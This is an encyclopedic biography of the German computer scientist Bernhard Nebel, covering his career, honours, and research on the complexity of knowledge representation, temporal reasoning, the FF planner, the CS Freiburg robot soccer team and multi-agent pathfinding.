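# Bernhard Nebel: career, research and public views of a German AI scientist

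## Who is Bernhard Nebel, and what has he done in the AI community?

Bernhard Nebel (born in Hamburg in 1956) is a German computer scientist who led the research group on Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Freiburg from 1996 until he retired in 2022. Other AI researchers know him mainly for theorems about how hard it is for machines to reason and plan, and for FF, a planning program that he and Jörg Hoffmann described in 2001. Outside the field, his most visible work was CS Freiburg, a robot soccer team that won three world titles. Late in his career he also worked on software that checks whether a plan is morally permissible. According to the University of Freiburg's page *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Nebel*, he has published more than 200 refereed papers and written or edited 14 books and conference volumes.

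### Some basic concepts

Knowledge representation is the branch of AI concerned with expressing facts and concepts in a formal language from which a program can draw conclusions. Suppose a program defines a parent as a person with at least one child and a mother as a female person with at least one child. It should then infer that every mother is a parent. Researchers call this relation subsumption. One concept subsumes another when everything that falls under the second must also fall under the first.

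Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a goal. For example, a robot fetching a cup from a locked kitchen has to work out that it must find the key first. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly as tasks get larger, so planning programs usually guide their search with a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal.

Much of Nebel's work concerns how much computation such tasks require, using the standard measures of theoretical computer science. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Going from 20 items to 40 multiplies the running time by four if it grows with the square of the size, but by about a million if it doubles with every added item. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when a polynomial-time method for it exists.

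NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding those solutions, and a method for one such problem would yield methods for all of them. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists believe they are harder still. These labels describe the worst case. An NP-complete problem can still be easy to solve for most of the examples that come up in practice, so it made sense for Nebel both to prove that planning is intractable and to help build fast planners.

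### From language programs to a chair in AI

Nebel came to these questions through the study of language. He studied computer science in Hamburg, with minors in psychology and linguistics, according to his profile in *Neugewaehlte Mitglieder 2009*, the volume in which the German academy of sciences Leopoldina introduced that year's new members. A bibliography at Netlib, an online archive of scientific software, lists technical reports he wrote as a student. In 1976 he co-wrote one on HASY, a program for the syntactic analysis of natural language, and another on extending a compiler for the programming language Pascal. He received his diploma in 1980.

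After civilian service at a Hamburg hospital, he returned to the university and worked there as a researcher from February 1982 to December 1984. (The months here and below come from Academia Europaea's entry *Bernhard Nebel*, which he last edited himself.) The project was HAM-ANS, a system that let people access very different bodies of information in ordinary German. The team demonstrated it on a hotel reservation, a traffic scene and a database. Nebel worked on the database side with Heinz Marburger, and he also seems to have written much of the underlying software. The reports under his name in Netlib cover the system's overall framework, memory allocation in the team's dialect of the programming language LISP, and a translator for moving code to dedicated LISP computers. Wolfgang Wahlster, who later supervised his doctorate, was also on the team.

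In January 1985 he moved to the Technical University of Berlin, where he worked on knowledge representation until June 1988. With Kai von Luck, Christof Peltason and Albrecht Schmiedel he developed BACK, a system in the tradition of KL-ONE, an earlier American language for defining concepts. BACK was a "hybrid" system in which one part held the definitions of concepts and another held facts about particular things, and the designers had to keep the two in balance. Nebel began to study how much computation such a system needed to draw its conclusions. His report on the complexity of reasoning in BACK came out in April 1987 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* a year later. He also studied circular definitions, in which a concept depends on itself.

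During his Berlin years, Nebel spent August to November 1985 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute in Marina del Rey. He and Norman Sondheimer designed a logical notation and a knowledge base from which a program could generate natural language, the reverse of his task in Hamburg. They presented the design at the American national AI conference in 1986.

From July 1988 to November 1989, Nebel was a guest researcher at IBM's Scientific Center in Stuttgart. He wrote there about belief revision, the problem of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts part of it, and worked with Gert Smolka on logics that describe objects by their attributes. A third report from 1989, "Terminological Reasoning is Inherently Intractable", whose title is its result, became one of his best-known papers.

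Saarland University awarded Nebel a doctorate in 1989 for a thesis on the formal foundations of knowledge representation. His supervisor, Wahlster, was by then a leading figure at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Saarbrücken. In DFKI's press release *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019), Wahlster counts Nebel among his former DFKI doctoral students. This slightly overstates DFKI's role, since by Nebel's own dates he joined only in December 1989 and so must have done most of the work for the thesis in Berlin and Stuttgart.

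He remained at DFKI as a senior researcher until September 1993. He worked on intelligent user interfaces, according to the centre's press release, and on knowledge representation, according to his Leopoldina profile. His bibliography supports both accounts. In 1993 he co-wrote the proposal for a "Personalized Plan-Based Presenter" with Wahlster, Elisabeth André and others, but most of his publications were about representation and the computation it requires. His work on representation included experiments. He compared the existing concept-reasoning systems with Jochen Heinsohn, Daniel Kudenko and Hans-Jürgen Profitlich, and tested which optimisations would make one of them, KRIS, run faster with Franz Baader and others.

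Nebel also began working on planning at DFKI. He and Christer Bäckström of Linköping University in Sweden analysed how hard planning is under various restrictions. With Jana Koehler, he compared the effort of adapting an old plan with that of making a new one. He also worked with Hans-Jürgen Bürckert on reasoning about time intervals.

The University of Ulm appointed Nebel associate professor of AI in October 1993. During his two and a half years there, he began asking about space the questions he had asked about time. In 1995 he published first results on how much computation is needed for qualitative spatial reasoning, which uses relations such as "inside" or "overlapping" instead of coordinates. He also continued working on belief revision and wrote a survey of complexity analysis in AI for the German journal *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

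Nebel became a full professor at the University of Freiburg in April 1996 and held the post until the end of March 2022. His research broadened there. He continued his theoretical work, but by 1997 he was also publishing on planning methods with Koehler, Hoffmann and Yannis Dimopoulos, and by 1999 on robots. Some encyclopedia pages still list him as holding the chair, but his own university page lists him as retired since 2022.

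### The Freiburg group

The Leopoldina profile describes the Freiburg group as highly regarded worldwide and as a regular prizewinner at international robotics and planning competitions. An academy is likely to praise a new member, but the prizes are documented. The group's news list at the University of Freiburg reports many awards for rescue robots, as well as wins in the International Planning Competition or its probabilistic counterpart in 2004, 2008, 2014 and 2018, each with a different planner. The 2018 team also had different people from the 2004 team, which suggests that the group kept training new researchers rather than relying on one good program.

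Much of the group's research took place within larger centres funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). From 2003 to 2014, Nebel coordinated the Freiburg site of the centre on spatial cognition, which combined computer science and psychology. DFG's *Project Details* lists him as head of one project on spatial planning and another on how background knowledge affects human spatial reasoning. He already had some training in psychology, which he had taken as a minor subject. In 2010 and 2011, he also spent eleven months as a senior fellow at FRIAS, the university's institute for advanced studies, working with the psychologist Brunna Tuschen-Caffier on how people cope with emergencies.

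From 2004 to 2015 he belonged to a second centre, AVACS, which studied the automatic verification of complex systems. The standard tool of verification, the model checker, searches the possible states of a system for a path to an error, much as a planner searches the possible states of a world for a path to a goal. Heuristics that guide planners can therefore guide model checkers too, and if an error exists, the program may find it without examining every other state. One of Nebel's AVACS projects was titled "Heuristic Search and Abstract Model Checking". In 2008 he, Sebastian Kupferschmid, Martin Wehrle and Andreas Podelski published "Faster than Uppaal", whose title refers to an established model checker for systems in which timing matters.

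The most decorated member of the group is Malte Helmert. In 2011, while still working in Nebel's group, he shared the Computers and Thought Award with Vincent Conitzer. The organisation behind the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gives this award to outstanding young researchers, and earlier winners include Terry Winograd, the first, in 1971 and Andrew Ng in 2009. The award committee cited Helmert's fundamental contributions to the theory and practice of planning and combinatorial search. He was the first German to win, according to the University of Freiburg's press release *Spitze in der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2011), in which Nebel called the award a great success for Helmert, for computer science in Freiburg and for AI in Germany. Helmert's planner Fast Downward had already won its track of the 2004 competition, and the article on it came second for the *Journal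 of Artificial Intelligence Research* prize for the best paper of the previous five years.

Jörg Hoffmann had won the same prize with Nebel in 2005, for the paper on FF. He has been a professor at Saarland University since 2012, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) later made him a Fellow, chiefly for his work on automatic planning. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Computer scientist Jörg Hoffmann receives international award*, he was one of only five scientists working in Germany to have received that honour since 1990. Nebel was also one of the five.

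### Conferences and the German Informatics Society

Computer scientists publish their results at conferences as much as in journals, so the people who chair the programme have real influence: they organise the reviewing and have the last word on which papers get in. Nebel held such posts for a decade and a half:

- programme co-chair of KR'92, the third international conference on the principles of knowledge representation and reasoning
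- programme co-chair of KI'94 and general chair of KI'97, both editions of the German annual conference on AI
- programme chair of IJCAI-01, the 2001 edition of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence
- conference co-chair of ICAPS'08, the international conference on automated planning and scheduling

IJCAI-01 was the largest of these jobs, since that conference covers all of AI and the others serve one specialty or one country. On a smaller scale, he, Peltason and von Luck edited the papers of a 1991 international workshop on terminological logics, the family of languages that BACK belonged to. In 1995 he co-edited the papers of a workshop in Rome on the same family, by then called description logics.

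Neither Nebel's university CV nor his Academia Europaea entry lists him as holding office in the AI section of the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, GI), although a researcher with his record would be an obvious candidate.

In 2019 the GI honoured him as one of ten formative figures of German AI history. The selection was part of #KI50, a project marking the GI's fiftieth anniversary and a national "science year" devoted to AI, and the Federal Ministry of Education and Research paid for it. Nominations were open to anyone for three weeks and produced more than 80 candidates. A jury of 18 experts, directed by the GI's AI section, then met in Berlin in mid-May and took almost seven hours to agree, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *#KI50 Project* (2019). The GI published the result on 27 May.

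The other nine were Elisabeth André, Wolfgang Bibel, Susanne Biundo-Stephan, Gerhard Brewka, Otthein Herzog, Bernhard Schölkopf, Jörg Siekmann, Wolfgang Wahlster and Stefan Wrobel. The Fraunhofer ICT Group, which hosted the ceremony with the GI in February 2020, lists a field for each. Nebel's is knowledge representation and reasoning, and planning. The list does not include the jury's reasons for choosing him.

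The jury could pick only living people, so the ten are not a ranking of everyone who shaped the field in Germany. The selection also strongly favours the kind of AI that Nebel practised. Four of the ten appear under knowledge representation and only Schölkopf and Wrobel under machine learning, although machine learning was the dominant approach by 2019. That is reasonable for a historical list, since German AI research in the 1980s and 1990s was largely about logic, language and representation. Half of the ten had also worked at DFKI at some point, as DFKI announced.

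### Fellowships, academies and the Walker award

Nebel received his first major fellowship in 2001 from the European AI association, then called ECCAI and now EurAI. The fellowship programme was two years old, and ECCAI limited it to 3% of the combined membership of its member societies. The Leopoldina admitted him to its section for information sciences on 15 July 2009. AAAI made him a fellow in 2010, citing his work in knowledge representation and reasoning, planning and robotics, and his "services to the international AI community". Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected him in 2011.

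The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest international computing society, named Nebel one of 71 new Fellows in its class of 2021, which the Freiburg group reported in January 2022. The programme is meant for the top 1% of members. According to the University of Freiburg's notice *ACM Names 71 Fellows for Computing Advances that are Driving Innovation*, he was nominated for his contributions to knowledge representation and reasoning and to automatic planning, and for their applications in robotics. AAAI had recognised his work in almost the same areas twelve years earlier.

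In July 2022, a few months after he retired, Nebel received the Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award. The IJCAI trustees created it in 1979 for senior scientists who have served the field throughout their careers. Earlier recipients include Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous early checkers program, and Wahlster, who received it in 2013. IJCAI (2022) cited Nebel's "substantial contributions" and his extensive service to the IJCAI organisation and to AI as a whole. It did not specify the service, which probably included running the programme of the 2001 conference.

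## What did he discover about reasoning and planning?

The more a formal language can express, the harder it usually is for a program to draw conclusions from it. Much of Nebel's theoretical work identifies how expressive a language can be before reasoning in it becomes intractable, first for languages that define concepts, then for statements about time and descriptions of actions. On the practical side, he and Jörg Hoffmann built FF, a planner that quickly solved many planning tasks of a kind that is intractable in general.

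### Definitions that explode

Hybrid systems such as BACK store definitions and facts separately. Nebel analysed them in *What is Hybrid in Hybrid Representation and Reasoning Systems?* (1989) and at book length in his thesis, which Springer published as *Reasoning and Revision in Hybrid Representation Systems* (1990). These systems depend on subsumption to work out where each concept belongs in the hierarchy.

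Designers in the 1980s hoped to keep subsumption fast by leaving out language constructs that slowed it down. To identify these constructs, researchers compared single concept expressions and ignored the rest of the knowledge base. According to *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological KR Systems*, subsumption proved tractable for simple languages but intractable for slight extensions of them. In *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK* (1988), Nebel proved that no tractable method could find every subsumption in BACK. The result also applied to KANDOR, a system that people had believed to be both complete and fast.

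One could still retreat to a smaller language. Nebel's *Terminological reasoning is inherently intractable* (1990) closed off that escape. It concerns a language with little more than "and" and "all", as in "a person all of whose children are doctors". A program can compare two expressions in this language in polynomial time if someone has written them out in full. But real terminologies use names, and one definition can refer to another. Suppose a trade association grades firms like this:

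- A grade 1 firm is one whose suppliers are all certified and whose customers are all certified.
- A grade 2 firm is one whose suppliers are all grade 1 firms and whose customers are all grade 1 firms.
- A grade 3 firm is one whose suppliers are all grade 2 firms and whose customers are all grade 2 firms.

If a program replaces each name with its definition, grade 1 contains "certified" twice, grade 2 four times and grade 3 eight times. Twenty definitions like these fit on a page, but the last one contains "certified" 1,048,576 times when expanded. The obvious method for deciding subsumption, expanding both concepts and comparing them, can therefore take exponential time even though the comparison itself is fast.

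The problem might still be tractable, since a cleverer program might avoid the expansion. For these firms it easily could, by storing what it has worked out about each grade. Nebel proved that no such shortcut works for every terminology, unless P = NP. In this language, a definition amounts to a set of paths ("the customers of its suppliers") with a condition at the end of each. One concept subsumes another if the second imposes every condition that the first does. When definitions refer to one another, a short terminology can describe an enormous set of paths. Comparing two such sets is as hard as comparing what two nondeterministic finite automata without loops, which are simple theoretical machines, will accept. That problem is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete in which a program can quickly check evidence for the answer "no" instead of "yes".

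Almost every system of the time included these two constructs, so designers could not fix the problem by trimming the language further. In practice the effect was small, because the blow-up depends on how deeply definitions are nested, and people rarely write long chains that double at every step. If anything, the theorem is a reason not to choose a language by its worst case alone. Nebel also studied how real systems behaved. *An Empirical Analysis of Terminological Representation Systems* (Heinsohn, Kudenko and colleagues, 1994) compared six of them and found them surprisingly diverse, although all six descended from KL-ONE.

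### Reasoning about time

In 1983 the American computer scientist James Allen proposed a way for programs to reason about time without dates or clocks, by describing how two intervals lie relative to each other. One can come before the other, meet it (end exactly when the other begins), overlap it, start it, finish it or fall during it. Each of these six relations has a converse, such as "after" for "before", and the intervals can also be equal. That makes 13 basic relations, exactly one of which holds between any two intervals.

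Often we know less than that. If we know only that a phone call came before or during a meeting, the program stores the set {before, during}. There are 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 such sets, from the empty set, which is a contradiction, to the full set, which carries no information. Each set is a relation in Allen's algebra.

The basic task is to decide whether a collection of such statements can all be true together. The usual method, path consistency, looks at three intervals at a time and rules out impossible relations between them. For example, if the call came before the meeting and the meeting before lunch, the call cannot have come after lunch. If no possible relation remains for some pair, the statements contradict each other. The running time grows with only the cube of the number of intervals, but the method misses some contradictions, as expected of a fast method, because the problem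 is NP-complete for the full algebra.

If a program uses only some of the 8,192 relations, the problem can become tractable. The largest well-known tractable set before Nebel's work, the "pointisable" relations, had 188 members. Nebel and Bürckert, in *Reasoning about Temporal Relations*, found one with 868, a little over a tenth of the algebra, and called it the ORD-Horn subclass. (The journal version appeared in 1995.)

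The definition translates each relation into conditions on the intervals' start and end points. Each condition is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, and each alternative has the form *a* ≤ *b*, *a* = *b* or *a* ≠ *b*. A relation is ORD-Horn if it has a translation in which each condition contains at most one ≤ or = alternative and any number of ≠ alternatives.

For example, suppose that X overlaps Y, starts Y or is finished by Y. Then X starts no later than Y and ends no later than Y, and they differ in their start or their end:

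X⁻ ≤ Y⁻, X⁺ ≤ Y⁺, and (X⁻ ≠ Y⁻ or X⁺ ≠ Y⁺)

Here X⁻ is the start of X and X⁺ its end. The full translation also includes some routine conditions, such as that each interval starts before it ends. The only condition with alternatives consists entirely of ≠, so the relation qualifies. "Before or after" does not, because it requires a choice between two orderings. Conditions with at most one positive alternative are known as Horn clauses, and a program can work through them by drawing forced conclusions, without guessing. Nebel and Bürckert also proved that path consistency detects every contradiction within the subclass, so existing programs could benefit without a new algorithm.

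A tractable subclass is maximal if adding any further relation makes the problem NP-complete. To prove this for ORD-Horn, Nebel and Bürckert had to cover each of the 7,324 relations outside it. They used a program that added each relation in turn and generated every relation that could then be expressed by reversing, intersecting and chaining. In every case, at least one of two particular relations appeared. They then proved by hand that either of these two, together with relations already in the subclass, is enough to encode a standard NP-complete problem. Because there were too many cases to check on paper, they published the programs in abstract form along with the proof.

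They also showed that ORD-Horn is the only maximal tractable subclass that contains all 13 basic relations. Other tractable subclasses exist, but they cannot express exactly how two intervals are related. One contains only "before or after" and "anything is possible". Constraints that use only these two relations can always be satisfied, because the intervals can be spread out along the line.

I would add one practical caveat: "before or after" is exactly what a scheduler needs to say that two jobs share a machine, and it lies outside the subclass. For problems like that a program still has to guess, but ORD-Horn cuts down the guessing.<br>

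A program that uses the ORD-Horn class can split a relation outside the class into a few ORD-Horn relations and try each one. If it split everything into basic relations instead, it might have to try up to 13 possibilities for every pair of intervals.

### What a planning language can express

Planning programs need a description of the available actions. In the classic language, STRIPS, an action has three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Later languages added conveniences such as conditional effects, which occur only in some circumstances. For instance, carrying a briefcase home also brings your keys home if they are inside it.

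By the late 1990s most planning researchers agreed that conditional effects made a planning language considerably more powerful, but nobody had a precise definition of "more powerful". Complexity classes could not distinguish the languages, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete with or without conditional effects. Nebel's *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2000) proposed a finer test, by which one language is at least as expressive as another if a compiler can translate the other's descriptions into it without making them, or the resulting plans, much longer.

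The compiler can run for any length of time, but its output can be only polynomially larger than its input. It also has to translate the actions without access to the starting state or the goal. Otherwise it could solve the whole task and output a trivial one with the same answer, which would make all planning languages count as equally expressive. Nebel then classified translations by how much longer the plans become: by at most a fixed number of steps, by a constant factor, or by a polynomial.

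Some features are only conveniences. If a language has no way to express that a door must *not* be locked, the compiler can add a new fact, "unlocked", and make every action that changes one fact change the other, without changing the length of plans.

Conditional effects are different. For example, carrying a briefcase home also moves whichever of ten items are inside it. One way to remove the conditions is to write a separate "carry home" action for every possible combination of contents. The plan gets no longer, but it now draws on 1,024 actions, and twenty items would require more than a million. The other way is to break the trip into small steps. The planner starts the trip, checks each item in turn, records which ones should move, and updates their locations only at the end, so that one effect cannot interfere with the condition for another. This needs few extra actions, but in Nebel's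 construction each original step can turn into as many as 3 + 2*m* steps, where *m* is the number of conditional effects, or 23 steps for ten items.

Nebel proved that if a translation lets the description grow only polynomially, it cannot always keep plans within a constant factor of their original length. An earlier method by Gazen and Knoblock produced exponentially many actions. Most researchers suspected that nobody could do better, and Nebel showed that they were right as long as plans have to stay short. He also proved that conditional effects cannot replace arbitrary logical formulas in an action's preconditions under the same limits on description size and plan length.

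This gives people who build planners a rough guide to which features they can leave to a translator and which the planner itself should handle. Nebel had faced that choice in 1997, when he, Jana Koehler, Hoffmann and Yannis Dimopoulos built IPP. It extended Graphplan, a planner by Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst that builds a "planning graph" showing, layer by layer, which facts could be true after each step and which actions could then apply. IPP added conditional effects to the graph in a way that Nebel later found to resemble his polynomial translation. Academia Europaea lists a 2008 honourable mention for an influential 1997 paper, probably the one on IPP, although Nebel published other work on planning that year.

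Much later, he returned to compilation and combined it with his early work on concepts. According to the University of Freiburg's publication list, he, Hoffmann and four co-authors showed in 2022 that background knowledge in one quite expressive concept language can be translated into a standard planning language, which lets planners handle it. They also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no such translation exists for a slightly richer concept language.

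### FF: planning as if nothing could go wrong

FF, short for Fast-Forward, searches forward from the starting state and uses a heuristic to choose where to go next. It computes this heuristic as if actions never made anything false, so a truck that drives from the depot to a customer is then in both places at once. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner had already used this simplification in their planner HSP. In *The FF Planning System* (2001), Hoffmann and Nebel changed how the planner computes and uses the estimate.

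HSP estimates the number of steps for each goal separately and adds up the results, so it counts shared steps more than once. If a truck has to deliver two parcels from the same depot to the same customer, HSP counts the drive twice and gets six steps. FF builds a planning graph for the simplified task and extracts an actual plan from it, called a relaxed plan. Here that plan is load, load, drive, unload, unload, so FF correctly counts five steps. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF uses a reasonably short one, which it can always find in polynomial time.

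For example, suppose a truck and a parcel are at a depot. The parcel has to get to the customer, and the truck has to end up back at the depot. There are four actions, and the real solution uses them all in this order: load at the depot, drive out, unload at the customer's and drive back. FF's first relaxed plan has only the first three, because in the simplified world the truck still counts as being at the depot after it drives out.

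| Situation | Steps really needed | FF's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Truck and parcel at the depot | 4 | 3 |
| Parcel loaded, truck at the depot | 3 | 2 |
| Truck at the customer's, parcel on board | 2 | 2 |
| Parcel delivered, truck at the customer's | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel delivered, truck back at the depot | 0 | 0 |

FF now looks for a state with an estimate lower than 3. Driving out empty leaves the estimate at 3, while loading the parcel lowers it to 2, so FF commits to loading the parcel. Driving out is the right next move, but the estimate stays at 2 because it only now includes the truck's return trip. Ordinary hill-climbing, which picks the neighbouring state with the best estimate each time, has no sign of progress here and may wander. FF instead uses what Hoffmann and Nebel call enforced hill-climbing. It searches systematically outwards, first one step ahead and then two, until it finds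 a state with a strictly lower estimate. Two steps ahead, the parcel is delivered and the estimate is 1, so FF adds both steps to its plan. The drive back then completes the plan.

FF also uses the relaxed plan to choose which actions to try. FF considers an action "helpful" if it achieves something that the relaxed plan needs after its first step. If the depot held a hundred other parcels that nobody had ordered, FF would not consider loading them. On one large scheduling task, the states that FF examined had 523,030 successors, of which only 7,663 counted as helpful.

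A more serious problem is that the estimate can miss dead ends. Suppose the truck has fuel for only one trip. The task is now impossible, but the estimate is still 3 because driving uses no fuel in the simplified world. In larger tasks, FF can use fuel on the wrong trip and reach a dead end. Enforced hill-climbing then fails because it never takes a step back, and FF starts again with a slower search that can backtrack. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding whether a task has any dead ends is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, so checking for them in advance is no solution.

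### How well FF worked

At the international planning competition in 2000, FF outperformed the other fully automatic planners and received an award for distinguished performance, along with a separate prize for planning the movements of lifts. It was orders of magnitude faster than its rivals in the scheduling domain. It was also the only planner to solve any full-sized games of FreeCell, a card game, and it solved four out of five. It did less well at stacking blocks, solving about two thirds of the harder tasks, while a planner called System-R solved them all. FF was sometimes much faster, though, and solved one task with 50 blocks in 1.27 seconds, compared with 892 seconds for System-R.

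People at the competition kept asking why FF did so much better than HSP when the two were so similar. To find out, Hoffmann and Nebel built eight versions with different combinations of FF's three main innovations and ran them on 939 tasks from 20 domains. The better estimate helped in many domains, but most of the speed came from enforced hill-climbing and helpful actions. But on tasks that involved moving objects in a briefcase, all four versions that used helpful actions failed every time, while plain hill-climbing with FF's estimate took about six seconds on average.

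Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledged that a greedy method could do so well on a PSPACE-complete problem because most of the standard test tasks were easy. In almost all of the test domains, a program can in principle find a plan in polynomial time, though not necessarily the shortest one. When they gave FF hard logical puzzles encoded as planning tasks, it solved the small ones but only two of the bigger ones. They also acknowledged that they had developed FF on some of the domains they later tested it on. A planner that is fast on simply structured tasks is still useful if many real tasks have that structure, and the lift problem, which came from industry, suggests that many do.

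The paper on FF won the 2005 IJCAI-JAIR prize, and later planners used its ideas. LAMA, which won its track of the 2008 competition, combined FF's estimate with a second heuristic, and Malte Helmert's Fast Downward kept the idea of helpful actions under the name "preferred operators".

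## How did his group get robots and other agents to act together?

Nebel's group first worked on teamwork with soccer robots, which shared what they saw by radio. Its later work was mostly theoretical and dealt with agents that have to get past one another in a tight space and agents that have to cooperate without communicating.

### CS Freiburg

Researchers set up RoboCup, an annual competition for soccer-playing robots, as a common test for AI and robotics. The Freiburg team joined its middle-size league in 1998 as CS Freiburg. "CS" stood for "computer science" and was a pun on the local football club, SC Freiburg. Teams of up to four robots played two ten-minute halves on a walled field about nine metres by five. The rules banned cameras above the field, so the robots had to rely on their own sensors. They could exchange radio messages, but no human could help them once the game started.

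| Year | CS Freiburg's result |
|---|---|
| 1998 | World champion |
| 1999 | Third |
| 2000 | World champion |
| 2001 | World champion |

Nebel's Academia Europaea entry gives the title years as 1998, 1999 and 2001, but 1999 is a mistake. *CS Freiburg*, a paper by Weigel, Gutmann, Nebel and others, lists titles in 1998, 2000 and 2001 and a third place in the team's one other tournament. For 1999, the group mostly left the hardware alone and worked on cooperation, such as passing the ball (Nebel, Gutmann and Hatzack 1999, *The CS Freiburg ’99 Team*).

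Each player was a modified commercial robot with a notebook computer, a laser scanner and a camera. To find its position, the robot picked out the straight lines in a laser scan and matched them to a hand-made map of the walls, ignoring short lines because they might be other robots. It combined the result with an estimate based on how far its wheels had turned, and was usually right to within about two centimetres. Anything left in the scan after the robot removed the walls had to be another player, though the scan could not show which team it was on. The laser sat too high to detect the ball, so the robots used the camera to look for the ball's colour.

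All the robots sent their own positions and everything they had seen to a computer beside the field, which merged the reports and sent the result back. This also distinguished teammates from opponents. If one Freiburg robot saw a player at the position another had reported as its own, that player was a teammate. The merged picture was 100 to 200 milliseconds old, so a robot used it only for objects it could not see itself.

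Reflections sometimes caused false sightings of the ball. If two robots saw the ball in front of the goal and a third reported it on the centre line, averaging the three reports would put the ball where no robot had seen it. The computer therefore divided the field into a grid, kept a probability for each cell and ignored reports far from the most likely cell. The first false report could still get through, but after a few more readings the two robots that agreed outweighed the third. At the 2000 tournament, this method would have thrown out 938 of 118,388 sightings (just under 1%).

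The goalkeeper had special hardware and always stayed in goal. The other three robots divided up three roles: one went for the ball, one supported that robot and one stayed back to defend. Each robot worked out where it would have to stand in each role and scored how easily it could get there. The robots then exchanged scores and looked for the division of roles with the highest total. Two robots with almost equal scores might have kept swapping roles, so a robot gave up its role only if a teammate's score was clearly better. In the 2001 games, robots kept a role for between five and eight seconds on average, and two of them held the same role for only about a tenth of a second at each change. If the radio failed, each robot kept to a fixed part of the field.

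Ten times a second, each robot also chose a skill to use, such as dribbling, passing, shooting or bouncing the ball off a wall. Each skill had preconditions and effects, like an action in a planning language. The current goal activated the skills that would achieve it, and these activated the skills that would make their preconditions true. For example, shooting requires having the ball, so a robot without the ball would go and get it. This gave the robots some of the foresight of planning, but took less time than computing a full plan.

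In *CS Freiburg 2001*, Weigel, Kleiner and colleagues attributed the third title to robust sensing and team play. That is plausible, but good team play depended on knowing where every robot was, and the laser method for locating them needed the walls. RoboCup replaced the walls with poles in 2002, and the group had to adapt the method to them.

The group also built an autonomous table-football machine. Academia Europaea lists a 2005 technology transfer award for it from EURON, a European network of robotics researchers.

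### Getting out of the way

Robots in a warehouse and aircraft taxiing at an airport have to reach their destinations without colliding, which is a more basic problem than soccer tactics. Researchers call this problem multi-agent pathfinding. In the simplest version, agents stand on the points of a network and take turns moving along a link to an empty neighbouring point.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, with a bay beside the middle one. Robot S is at the left end and has to get to the right end. Robot C is at the right end and has to get to the middle. C has to drive through the middle into the bay, let S pass and then come back out, because S can never get past if C stays in the middle. This takes five moves, and the task would be impossible without the bay.

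In 1984, Daniel Kornhauser, Gary Miller and Paul Spirakis showed that when agents can use every link in both directions, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a task has a solution. Finding the shortest solution, however, is NP-complete. For networks with one-way links, researchers had solved only special cases when Nebel took up the problem.

Nebel (2019) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. A robot that moves aside on a two-way link can come back later, but on a one-way link it may be unable to return, so a bad early choice can block the other robots.

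The proof turns logic puzzles into problems of moving robots. In these puzzles, one has to make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list, such as "x or y or not z", holds. Nebel represents each variable by a robot that has to enter one of two bays, "true" or "false". He represents each condition by a robot that has to drive through one of these bays afterwards. The layout keeps the variable robots in place until the condition robots have passed.

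In this example, the condition robot can use x's "false" bay, y's "false" bay or z's "true" bay. If x is true, the x robot stands in x's "true" bay, leaving the "false" bay empty for the condition robot to pass through. If x and y are false and z is true, all three bays are occupied and the condition robot is stuck. All the robots can therefore reach their destinations exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no polynomial-time method can decide whether they can do so for every network unless P = NP.

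The problem might still have been harder than NP-complete. To rule that out, Nebel needed to show that every solvable task has a solution of polynomial length, which a program can check quickly. The difficult case was strongly connected networks, where every point can be reached from every other. Robots in these networks can keep returning to the same places while the others are in new positions, so a solution might have to pass through an enormous number of arrangements. Nebel conjectured that this is never necessary, and called the conjecture the short solution hypothesis.

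Three years later, Nebel (2022) proved the hypothesis in *The Small Solution Hypothesis for MAPF on Strongly Connected Directed Graphs*. In a strongly connected network, every link is part of a loop, so robots can undo a move by driving around the loop. Suppose a one-way loop has four points, with robot A at point 1 and robot B at point 3, and A moves to point 2. Both robots can then drive on to their starting points, which undoes A's move in seven steps. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the network's size. In effect, robots can travel the wrong way along a one-way link without needing too many extra steps, so the 1984 result for two-way links also applies to these networks.

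Nebel wrote that this "should have been obvious to everybody". Ardizzoni, Saccani and colleagues (2022) had noticed it shortly before him, in *Multi-Agent Path Finding on Strongly Connected Digraphs*, but he thought their proof was incomplete, and they had not drawn the conclusion about the length of solutions.

The harder part of the proof deals with robots that can all move at once around a full loop. Driving against the arrows does not help here, because a loop that ignores the arrows may have no one-way equivalent. Nebel treated each rotation as a reshuffling of the robots. He showed that where two loops meet, a short series of rotations can usually make three robots change places and leave all the others where they were. A known theorem then limits how many rotations any solvable task needs. Two layouts with six points were exceptions. As with the ORD-Horn proof, he used a program, this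 time to go through 144 ways of extending these layouts, which left three types for him to solve individually.

Pathfinding with one-way links is therefore NP-complete in general, but takes only polynomial time on strongly connected networks, where robots can get from any point to any other. This is a good reason to design warehouses that way, because a program can then quickly tell whether a task is possible, though Nebel expected the result to have little practical impact.

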